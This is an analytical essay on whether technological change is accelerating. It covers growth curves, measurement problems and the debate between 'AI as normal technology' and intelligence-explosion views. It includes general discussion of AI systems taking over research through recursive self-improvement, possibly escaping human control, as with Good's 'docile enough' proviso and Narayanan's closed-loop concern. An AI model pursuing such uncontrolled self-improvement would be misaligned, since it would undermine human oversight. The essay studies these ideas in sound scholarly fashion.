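# Is technological change accelerating, and will future change be only a faster version of the past?

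## What it means for technological change to accelerate

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances faster over time, so that each decade brings more new machines and methods than the one before. People care about it mainly because of what it implies about the future. If the pace has been rising for centuries, the coming decades may bring the same kind of change at a higher speed, or the rise may end in a break. Most writers now picture that break as the moment when machines take over the work of inventing and past trends no longer help predict the future. Deciding between these possibilities requires defining "faster", because people who argue about acceleration often mean different things by it.

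### A claim with a long history

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a private conversation between Ulam and John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in an article published after von Neumann's death, and he does not say which of them said what.

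Von Neumann himself wrote about a more practical problem in a 1955 essay for the magazine *Fortune*, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' blog post *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018). He described an "accelerating industrial revolution" that had run into a limit. The world had run out of the spare geographical and political room that had kept earlier growth safe, though technological progress itself had not reached a limit.

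The journalist Alvin Toffler took the claim to a mass audience. In *Future Shock* (1970), he warned that millions of ordinary people would face "an abrupt collision with the future" by the end of the century. He used "future shock" to mean the stress of too much change in too short a time, as Kirkus Reviews (1970) summarised it. He also argued that "technology feeds on itself" because each technology makes others possible, a line quoted in Erasmatazz's personal essay *Future Shock* (2025).

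The American historian Henry Adams had tried to quantify the same impression long before. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he used coal as his measure and estimated that the useful power people drew from it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. That is roughly 7.2 per cent a year, or a sixty-fourfold rise over the period. Adams called this acceleration, and in the everyday sense he was right, since the amount added each decade kept doubling, but the growth rate was constant. To show that the growth rate itself had risen, he had to go back to the eighteenth century, before his statistics began, and guess at a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range technology forecasts, by 1909 Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later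 than 2025.

Adams also recorded the opposite mistake. Two generations of thinkers, including John Stuart Mill, had expected the burst of new power to be followed by a stationary period, and many still expected it when they died.

Sceptics often point out that many generations have called their own pace of change unprecedented. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, makes this argument by setting a passage from Toffler beside a similar one from 2014 by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT. ITIF concludes that people overrate the few things that change quickly around them, and that the present pace is no faster than that of earlier eras and probably slower than some. The music critic Ted Gioia makes a related argument in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*. He argues that people,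 not machines, caused the upheavals of the American 1960s, which would mean that Toffler attributed to technology a shock that had other causes.

The repetition weakens the feeling as evidence, but the generations who felt it were not necessarily deluded. Adams's coal figures, taken at face value, double every ten years, so each decade adds as much as all of earlier history. Even with a constant growth rate like this, every generation could truthfully say that it had seen more change than any before it.

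### Six patterns of growth

Suppose some measure of technology stands at 100 and rises by 10 in the first period. What happens afterwards can follow several patterns.

If a quantity rises by 10 every year, its growth is linear. If it rises by 10, then 11, then 12, and so on, the yearly increase is growing, and many people would call that acceleration. Yet its percentage growth rate eventually falls, because the total grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly increase does.

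A constant growth rate, say 10 per cent each period, gives exponential growth. The doubling time is then constant too, at a little over seven periods.

A rising growth rate (10 per cent, then 11, then 12) is stronger than either, and the word "acceleration" is best kept for it. Such growth is super-exponential, meaning that its doubling time shrinks and it eventually overtakes every exponential curve.

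In the extreme case, called singular growth, the growth rate climbs so steeply that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest version is a hyperbola such as 1,100 divided by (11 − *t*), where *t* is the number of periods elapsed. It starts at 100 and has no finite value at period 11. A rising growth rate is not enough to produce this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a mathematical study of feedback in AI research, gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. If this pattern continued, the quantity would soon be enormous, but it would never become infinite. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Those who use such formulas expect them to fit for a while and then fail.

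A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, adds the most per period halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off.

The table follows all six patterns from the same start. The logistic curve in it has a ceiling of 400.

| Pattern | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | Growth rate in period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount each period (+10) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 180 | 200 | 300 | 5.3% |
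| Rising amount (+10, +11, +12 …) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 160 | 208 | 245 | 490 | 8.4% |
| Constant growth rate (10%) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 214 | 259 | 673 | 10% |
| Rising growth rate (10%, 11%, 12% …) | 100 | 110 | 122 | 137 | 176 | 275 | 386 | 3,445 | 19% |
| Singular growth | 100 | 110 | 122 | 138 | 183 | 367 | 1,100 | none | 100% |
| Logistic curve | 100 | 110 | 121 | 132 | 156 | 194 | 219 | 326 | 6.2% |

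After two periods the six values are within about 2 points of one another, and after three they range only from 130 to 138. Growth rates separate the patterns sooner than levels do, but they are harder to measure. If each measurement of the level is typically off by 3 per cent, the growth rate calculated from two neighbouring measurements is off by about 4 percentage points, which is about the whole spread in growth rates between the slowest and fastest patterns in period 3. Identifying the pattern therefore requires either very accurate data or data from many periods.

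The logistic curve is especially hard to extrapolate, because its ceiling barely affects the early data. Fisher and Severini describe a forecast by Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent much of his career fitting such curves. From the early years of internet adoption, he estimated that use would level off at around 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Even this was a favourable case, because a share of the population must have a ceiling at or below 100 per cent, whereas nobody knows whether technology as a whole has one.

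### Two views of the future, and what "break" can mean

The continuation view holds that future innovation will work as past innovation did, only faster. People will keep making discoveries with better instruments, each discovery will make some later ones easier, and firms and governments will adapt as they have before, with considerable strain. Supporters of this view can point out that printing and the computer both changed how people do research without ending the need for researchers. The view is compatible with either a constant or a rising growth rate, since yearly change gets larger even when the growth rate is constant.

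The break view holds that a coming change will do that, and the usual candidate is AI that carries out research. Until now, technology has depended on human minds, which take decades to raise and train and which nobody can copy. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's survey of the mathematical models, concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once "mental capital" can be copied like software. On this view, earlier tools are a poor precedent because they helped inventors but did not replace them.

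Fisher and Severini describe technological change as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up further progress. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations clear them, growth stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if innovations pull ahead, growth runs away. Fisher and Severini think that a preference among these outcomes rests on beliefs about history that technical expertise cannot settle. That seems fair for the distant future, but it is too strong for the past and present, where people can at least try to measure which outcome has occurred.

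A good part of the quarrel comes from the word "break" itself. Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and complained that writers mix them freely. For the present question it is enough to separate three things:

- The growth law may change, for instance from a constant growth rate to a rising one.
- The inventor may change, from human to machine.
- Events may outrun people's ability to predict them and adapt to them.

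These often appear together, but they don't have to. For example, machines could replace humans as inventors without any change in the growth law. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human ability stays fixed while machine ability rises along a straight line. If humans are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 5 a year, machines draw level after 18 years and then move ahead, without any acceleration. The takeover would probably still feel sudden, because people barely notice differences between machines that are all far below human ability.

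Ord considers a case in which AI makes AI research run at ten times its human pace, so that a decade of progress takes one year. A doubling time of ten years would become one year, but the curve would keep its shape. In that respect, the future would be a faster version of the past. Ord thinks this could still be dangerous, because society would have a tenth of the time to respond. A person can therefore reject runaway growth and still expect a break in who does the inventing and in people's ability to keep up.

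The growth law can also change while the inventors stay human. In one model that Sandberg reviews, larger populations produce more ideas and better technology supports larger populations, and this loop leads to singular growth. A change in the growth law also need not be overwhelming. No one alive would notice if growth rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, although the doubling time would fall from about 690 years to about 350.

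Events can outrun people even if change is not accelerating in either of the other two senses. Toffler's future shock was a complaint about human inventors and human limits. Adams thought that the average mind had already succumbed by 1850, and that one more generation at the same rate "would require a new social mind". A constant growth rate is enough if the amount of new material doubles every decade and a person's capacity to absorb it does not.

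### Why the answer depends on the measure

Even with the patterns defined, the same progress can fit more than one of them. Ord's example is chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, its Elo rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning go from 1 to 1 at the start to 10 to 1 after eight years, 100 to 1 after sixteen and 1,000 to 1 after twenty-four, which is exponential growth of about 33 per cent a year. The share of games it wins (leaving draws aside) goes from 50 per cent to 91, then 99, then 99.9, and so flattens out. Accurate graphs of the same progress could therefore support claims that chess programs are improving steadily, explosively or hardly at all.

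An Elo rating is, up to some constants, the logarithm of playing strength as measured by the odds of winning. Taking a logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, and it can turn a rising growth rate into a constant one. But Ord points out that if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. Whether growth is singular in this sense therefore depends less on the choice of scale than whether it is accelerating.

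Some sensitivity remains, though. A machine might fail at 10 jobs in every 100 one year, then at 8, 6, 4, 2 and none in the years that follow. Its failure rate falls in a straight line, but its number of jobs per failure goes from 10 to 12.5, 17, 25, 50 and then infinity. On paper this is a singularity, but the machine has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of job. Ord makes this point about the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, and puts the time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability based on how long a task a system can complete, in much the same class.

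A growth rate is of little use unless zero on the scale means "none" and doubling the number doubles something that matters. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that a program improved by 10 per cent in Elo. Computing speed meets the first condition, but ITIF doubts that it meets the second, because a computer that runs twice as fast still does the same things and is not worth twice as much to its owner. Economic output comes closer to what people care about but has its own problems. Because no single measure is reliable, a claim of acceleration is stronger if it holds on several measures that nobody chose for the shape of their curves.

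### Invention, improvement and diffusion

"Technological change" also covers at least three activities. Invention produces something new, improvement makes an existing thing better or cheaper, and diffusion spreads an invention into use in homes, factories and offices. Patent counts mostly reflect invention and chip speeds mostly reflect improvement, while the share of households that own a telephone measures diffusion.

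Any of these can speed up while the others do not. ITIF gives the example of the telephone, which spread more slowly than the mobile phone did. Most Americans were poor when the telephone went on sale, and no device spreads quickly among people who cannot afford it. The mobile phone's faster spread, which enthusiasts read as a sign of acceleration, may therefore reflect richer households rather than faster invention. ITIF similarly describes the smartphone as a large innovation but also one more step in four or five decades of steady progress in computing, and says later models have brought only small gains.

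ITIF recommends looking at the development of technology rather than its adoption. That suits a study of inventors, but adoption is the better measure for Toffler's question of how much change ordinary people have to absorb, because an invention doesn't affect them until it is used. The distinction also matters for the break view, because machines that did research might multiply inventions within months while factories, regulators and buyers' habits still slowed their spread.

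### Which observations would decide between the views

If technological change is steady, a measure of it with meaningful units should grow at a constant rate through several doublings. Record yearly additions would not be evidence against steady change, since steady exponential growth sets a new record every year. If the additions kept rising while the growth rate fell, that would suggest slower-than-exponential growth, possibly the middle of a logistic curve.

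The view that future change will be only a faster version of the past requires evidence that growth rates are rising on several independent measures. It also requires that familiar causes explain the rise, such as more researchers, more money and better instruments, with people still doing the parts of the work that tools cannot. This view can be tested, because if it is right, progress should slow down when human research effort stops growing.

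By contrast, growth rates that keep rising while human effort stays flat, and that rise along with the share of research machines do, would suggest a break in the growth law. A change of inventor needs separate evidence about how much research machines complete without people directing them or stepping in when they fail. That share could approach 100% even if no growth rate changed. The signs that events are outrunning people would be forecasters with good records starting to miss badly, or laws and safety tests going out of date before they take effect.

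Singular growth is the hardest of these to establish. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, no finite run of measurements can confirm it or rule it out, because slow growth can speed up later and growth that looks singular at first can slow down. He suggests also tracking the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the feedback loop takes, such as the time from one AI model to the successor it helps to build. In his model, growth cannot become singular unless that time shrinks towards zero.

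## The arguments for faster continuation and for a break

People on both sides argue from the history of invention and agree about much of it. They disagree about whether its pattern depended on the inventors being human.

### The case for the same process at a higher speed

The continuation argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Inventors make new things by recombining things that already exist.
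2. Many people work on each invention, so no single mind sets the pace.
3. An invention comes into use at the speed at which people, firms and governments change their habits and rules.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity and the computer) followed this pattern, even when they gave inventors better tools.
5. Therefore better tools, including AI, will speed the process up and leave its workings alone.

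The historian George Basalla and the economist W. Brian Arthur made the best-known cases for recombination. In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), Basalla repeatedly found predecessors of inventions that seemed to come from nowhere. Eli Whitney's cotton gin had a forerunner in a hand-cranked roller gin from India, and Joseph Henry's early electric motor rocked back and forth like the beam of a steam engine. Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology consists of parts that are themselves technologies. A jet engine joins a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, all of which engineers had already used elsewhere. He added that recombination isn't the only source of new technology, because the stock of parts also grows when someone learns to exploit a new natural effect, such as X-rays.

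In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If rivals are usually this close, losing one genius delays an invention only a little, and giving all the rivals a better tool makes it happen sooner.

Such tools are the reason for the word "faster" in the conclusion. A chemist can use a computer to rule out, in an afternoon, compounds that would once have taken months to test. But the chemist still chooses the question, and people still have to build the factory and satisfy regulators.

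### AI as normal technology

The fullest recent version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its large economic effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be a major one.

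The essay's central distinction is between methods, applications and adoption, which move at different speeds. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. In slides for a World Bank conference that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives the example of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. One product built on them is a code editor with AI built in, which early adopters use to write simple apps for themselves. The distant end point is software tailored to each person. A better model can become available to millions of people overnight, but the last step can still take years.

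Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes do the most harm. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their argument, gives the example of a hospital program made by the company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program performed poorly in clinics. Many such systems still use decades-old statistical methods, partly because of safety rules and the messiness of real settings.

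In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why even excellent AI may change less than people expect. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so those tasks rarely hold an organisation back. The main obstacles are often regulation or the difficulty of getting many parties to change together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm done by the delay. In fields such as law, competition can cancel the gains, since neither client is better off if both sides in a dispute can draft twice as many documents.

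This version of the continuation view doesn't depend on slow AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even fast-improving systems to have slow effects, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. That guards against overreaction to the news, but it also means that only evidence about AI's use and its consequences can count against the thesis.

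The speed of institutions isn't fixed, either. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that electricity took about four decades to reach 70 per cent of American households and the telephone about six, but that diffusion times fell over the twentieth century. Some of that fall may reflect rising incomes, as ITIF argued about the mobile phone. Either way, the early cases are not enough to show that diffusion is still slow.

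Narayanan and Kapoor first thought bias explained why AI feels so much faster than earlier technologies, but they later changed their minds. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, and deciding not to takes effort too. This is close to Toffler's future shock, and it can happen even if organisations are adapting no faster than before.

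### The critics, and how the reply has changed

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on an online forum, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about the labour market of 2035. It objects to their reasoning that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions but little evidence about the technology they are adopting. It also argues that every earlier general-purpose technology gave human minds better ways to act on the world, whereas AI does some of the thinking.

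The critic is right that the inference fails, since invention can change while diffusion keeps its usual pace. But slow diffusion still matters to most people. If hospitals take twenty years to change how they treat patients, patients wait that long for the new treatment, however strange the technology is.

A sharper dispute is over whether AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is not, in any useful sense. The critic replies that they have made this true by definition, since any improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team. After the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, he argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. But by the critic's account, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

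Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated the chess example. They say that chess rewards raw speed, while trained humans are already close to the best anyone could do at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic answers with protein structures, which programs predict from a protein's chemical sequence. Human-led methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI program, reached about 90. Speed was not the obstacle, and people had mistaken a human limit for a natural one. This is a better example than chess because it comes from real science, but a predicted structure is only an early step towards a drug. It shows a machine taking over one part of the inventor's job while the rest of the process stays in place.

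The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. He expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and eventually to produce systems so capable that today's estimates of what AI cannot do will no longer matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that Alexander had mostly not addressed their argument. They wrote that an AI system cannot remove the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI by improving its own design, because those bottlenecks lie outside the system. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan also said that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual patterns. But he and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be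 wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

That concession has since moved into the main text. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

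Narayanan gave his reasons in a note about a chart from the AI company Anthropic that tracks how much of its research AI carries out. He compares research to software engineering, where many people had expected a year earlier that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that stage, he says, but they ship only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects the same in research, with AI taking any task that someone can specify and people remaining the bottleneck because they do the hard-to-define work between tasks. He thinks this bottleneck also keeps people in control, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could upset that balance.

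So Narayanan now accepts that the normal pattern could end, and says roughly how. He and Alexander differ on whether the loop will close soon and how much it would change outside the laboratory. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for his view if he expects machines to reach something like general human ability over a few decades. That criticism seems right, but the account of how technology spreads doesn't depend on the label.

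### Good and Vinge

The argument for a break is older than any of these systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it was more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

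The early steps are hard to fault, since Good built the ability to design machines into his definition. The weak step is from better machines to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before (5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on). Every machine would improve on its designer, yet capability would level off about 21 per cent above the start. An explosion requires gains in design ability to keep up with the growing difficulty of each improvement, and Good gave no measurement of either.

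Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's idea in a 1993 essay and made it famous as the technological singularity. He compared the singularity to the rise of humans among the animals. Evolution solves problems by trial and error over generations, whereas people can solve them thousands of times faster by trying out plans in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans behind in the same way. Vinge concluded that change would come faster than in any earlier technical revolution and that people today cannot know what lies beyond the singularity. Later he stressed that the rules change at a singularity and what follows is harder to predict, but that nothing need become infinite.

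The conclusion about unpredictability drew strong objections when a group of futurists discussed Vinge's essay in 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that greater-than-human intelligence doesn't imply unpredictability. If people build the first such machines, they may influence what the machines value, and knowing a capable machine's values makes its actions much easier to predict. He added that anyone who believed in total unpredictability would have no reason to try to steer events, since they couldn't foresee the result of any action.

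Vinge said that advanced minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The economist Robin Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think in abstractions at all. People can, and they can also work in groups to understand systems that no individual could follow. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point at which it suddenly becomes unknowable. This is a good answer to the claim that the future is unknowable in principle, but it helps less with the practical problem, because a group that can understand something in principle may still need ten years to do it.

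### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In 1998 Hanson also objected to the idea of runaway growth, in which an engineer makes himself 1 per cent smarter, uses the extra ability to do it again sooner, and so on without limit. Hanson pointed out that this assumes the task stays equally hard. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of further schooling eventually falls, because teachers cover the most useful ideas first. For decades, engineers had designed computer chips with the help of better computers, but chips had not improved at a rising rate, because the problems became harder as the engineers became more able.

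He added that a single gain in intelligence makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which raises the level of output but does not by itself make output grow faster afterward. That is correct for one improvement, but the break argument is about improvements that keep producing further improvements, so it depends on how strong each round of improvement is.

Hanson noted that average intelligence test scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating, even though people had found better ways to think and teach. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a steady rise in IQ points, like one in Elo points, is compatible with almost any pattern of growth in what people can do.

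In 2008 Hanson debated the question at length on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky based his argument on what he called optimisers, processes that steer the world towards some outcomes over others. Natural selection is an optimiser that produced brains, but the brains did not redesign natural selection. Human brains are also optimisers, and they produced writing, science and computers while their own design hardly changed. Every feedback loop in human history therefore included a part that stayed fixed. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no such part, so Yudkowsky concluded that past growth curves were a poor guide to what it would do.

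Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of this argument in a 1996 essay. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then programs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years and makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky did not treat this as a forecast, but it shows how a steady human trend could become singular growth solely because programs replaced humans as the researchers. The argument leaves out a lot, such as chip factories, which do not run faster when the designers think faster.

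Hanson tested the claim against a historical case. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and much of modern computing, but it never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the tools had not improved the team's brains, which still limited most of the work. This defends his theory, but if every case with human inventors is irrelevant, history cannot support the break view either, and the argument must rest on theory and on what AI systems now do.

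Much of the 2008 debate was about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the architecture of minds might make this possible. Hanson expected capable AI to need a vast amount of accumulated knowledge, which many groups would build up and trade. Later AI partly supports both views. Large language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest, but a single general method has worked in many fields, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

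Hanson, too, expected more than simple continuation. He thought machines that could replace human labour would make the world economy double in weeks or months, instead of the fifteen years or so it takes now. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly over whether the change would spread through the whole economy or start in one laboratory.

### Where Kurzweil belongs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the most famous person to predict the singularity, but much of his reasoning fits the continuation view. He set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and then in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It holds that each stage of evolution produces better methods, which bring on the next stage sooner, and that technology continues biological evolution.

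Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows a logistic curve. When it levels off, he argued, pressure builds for a replacement that starts a new curve, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes. He claimed that technology as a whole therefore keeps advancing, and that its growth rate also rises. He estimated that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This growth is faster than exponential, but he doubted that it would become infinite in a finite time.

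Yet he also predicted that by 2045 machine intelligence would so far exceed human intelligence that human life would change irreversibly, with people merging with their machines along the way. In his account, the growth law continues smoothly through that date, but life as people know it ends, and people who have not merged with machines can no longer keep up.

This combination makes sense, but the law is weaker than its name suggests. A new technology has often arrived as an old one reached its limits, but nothing guarantees that the next will arrive in time. The analogy with evolution doesn't either, since evolution also produced species, such as horseshoe crabs, that have changed little in hundreds of millions of years. Kurzweil needs a reason why replacements keep coming faster, and the best candidate is the first point in the continuation argument, that more inventions give inventors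 more to combine.

### Does recombination lead to runaway growth?

Arthur suggested that once a society has enough building blocks, the possibilities explode. From *n* blocks one can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more, so ten blocks give 1,013 combinations and twenty give more than a million. Most would be useless, but even if only one in a million made engineering sense, each additional block would roughly double the number of sensible ones.

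If only pairs of technologies can combine, a society with 100 technologies has 4,950 possible combinations. If one pair in 500 yields a new technology each year, the society gains about 10 technologies a year, a growth rate of 10 per cent. Once it has 200 technologies, it has 19,900 pairs and gains about 40 technologies a year, a growth rate of 20 per cent. This growth is singular because the growth rate doubles whenever the number of technologies doubles.

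On these assumptions, the continuation argument's opening premise implies runaway growth. History has not followed that path, so some assumption must be wrong, most likely the one that someone tries every combination. If 1,000 inventors can each examine only five pairs a year, they examine 5,000 pairs and find 10 new technologies, whether the society has 100 technologies or 10,000. The stock of technologies then grows by the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls.

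The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory on this limit in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, possible ideas eventually multiply faster than the resources for developing them. The work needed to turn ideas into usable form then limits long-run growth, which settles at a constant rate that depends on how much society invests in that work.

Old inventions also lose their value as ingredients. Few engineers now start a new design from a vacuum tube. In 2014 the complexity researchers Ricard Solé, Daniel Amor and Sergi Valverde analysed models that vary how many earlier technologies each new one requires and how technologies age. If old inventions remain available for a very long time, the number of inventions can become infinite at a finite date, but only under some conditions. If inventions become obsolete on a typical timescale, no singularity occurs, and invention slows until the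 total grows by the same number each year. In the example above, if only the newest 100 technologies are worth combining, there are always 4,950 useful pairs and about 10 inventions a year.

Recombination alone is therefore compatible with linear, exponential and singular growth, depending on how many combinations inventors can test and how long old parts stay useful. This is a problem for Kurzweil, whose argument needs more than an expanding stock of parts. It is also a problem for the continuation view, because if the limits of human effort kept recombination from producing runaway growth, those limits would no longer apply once inventors were not human.

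### Does the precedent cover machine inventors?

Taken to its limit, the argument that future change will follow past patterns would rule out any change greater than all earlier ones, but such changes have happened, including the appearance of humans. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the Roman poet Lucretius on a similar mistake by a man who thinks the largest river he has seen is the largest there is.

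A historical precedent should guide predictions only where its causes still apply. Institutions would still have to adopt what machines invented, so the premise that new technology spreads slowly would still hold. But the premise that many people work on each invention would not, because AI researchers could be copied, unlike trained humans. The history of electricity and earlier computers provides little evidence about the effects of such copying, since people did most of the inventing in every case.

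How much this matters depends on how much of the work people would still have to do. If machines made nine-tenths of the work of invention instantaneous and people did the rest at their usual speed, inventions would arrive ten times as fast. If people did only a hundredth of the work, inventions would arrive a hundred times as fast. Either change would be very large, but it would still be a one-off rise in speed. This particular limit disappears only when the human share reaches zero, which is why Narayanan's "work between tasks" is so important to the dispute.

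Other limits would remain. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge, the philosopher Max More pointed out that even a very fast mind must run experiments and wait for the results, and would need the cooperation of slower minds. A new drug, for example, has to be tested in people, and their bodies take time to respond. A break is more likely in AI research than in medicine, because much of the work is writing programs and testing them on computers, with no patients and few outside users. *Lab vs. Life* therefore contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which methods improve through repeated real-world use.

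Even in that favourable setting, ideas may become harder to find. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. His comparison is imperfect because many ideas in AI research, unlike those in mathematics, have to be tested in large and expensive training runs.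 An AI that produced good ideas quickly would still have to wait for computers to test them.

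## Models of feedback: steady growth, faster growth or runaway growth

Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This implies a threshold above which each round of improvement speeds up the next instead of slowing it. Economists and AI researchers have written several equations for this threshold, most of which are versions of one short formula.

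### One formula and its exponent

Let *A* be the level of technology, on some scale with meaningful units, and suppose that its yearly change depends only on the level already reached:

yearly change in A = k × A^r

The constant *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent *r* describes how much existing technology helps people make more of it. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). If *r* is 1, the growth rate stays at *k*, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If *r* is anywhere above 1, the growth rate rises fast enough in this formula for *A* to reach infinity at a finite date.

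The table starts every curve at 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

| Exponent r | After 5 years | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 times as long |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | the same |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite | 0.7 times as long |
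| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | none | none | half as long |

The last column shows where the infinities come from. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) times the length of the first doubling. That sum never exceeds 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

Near the threshold, the exponent is almost impossible to estimate from a graph. With *r* at 1.1, technology reaches 2.87 after ten years, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth. The curves differ by only about 5 per cent at that point, although only the first reaches infinity, in year 100.

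### Researchers and harder ideas

The formula leaves out the people who do the research. The economist Charles Jones put them in with a model he published in 1995, which AI forecasters have since borrowed:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, since two teams working at once sometimes find the same thing. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

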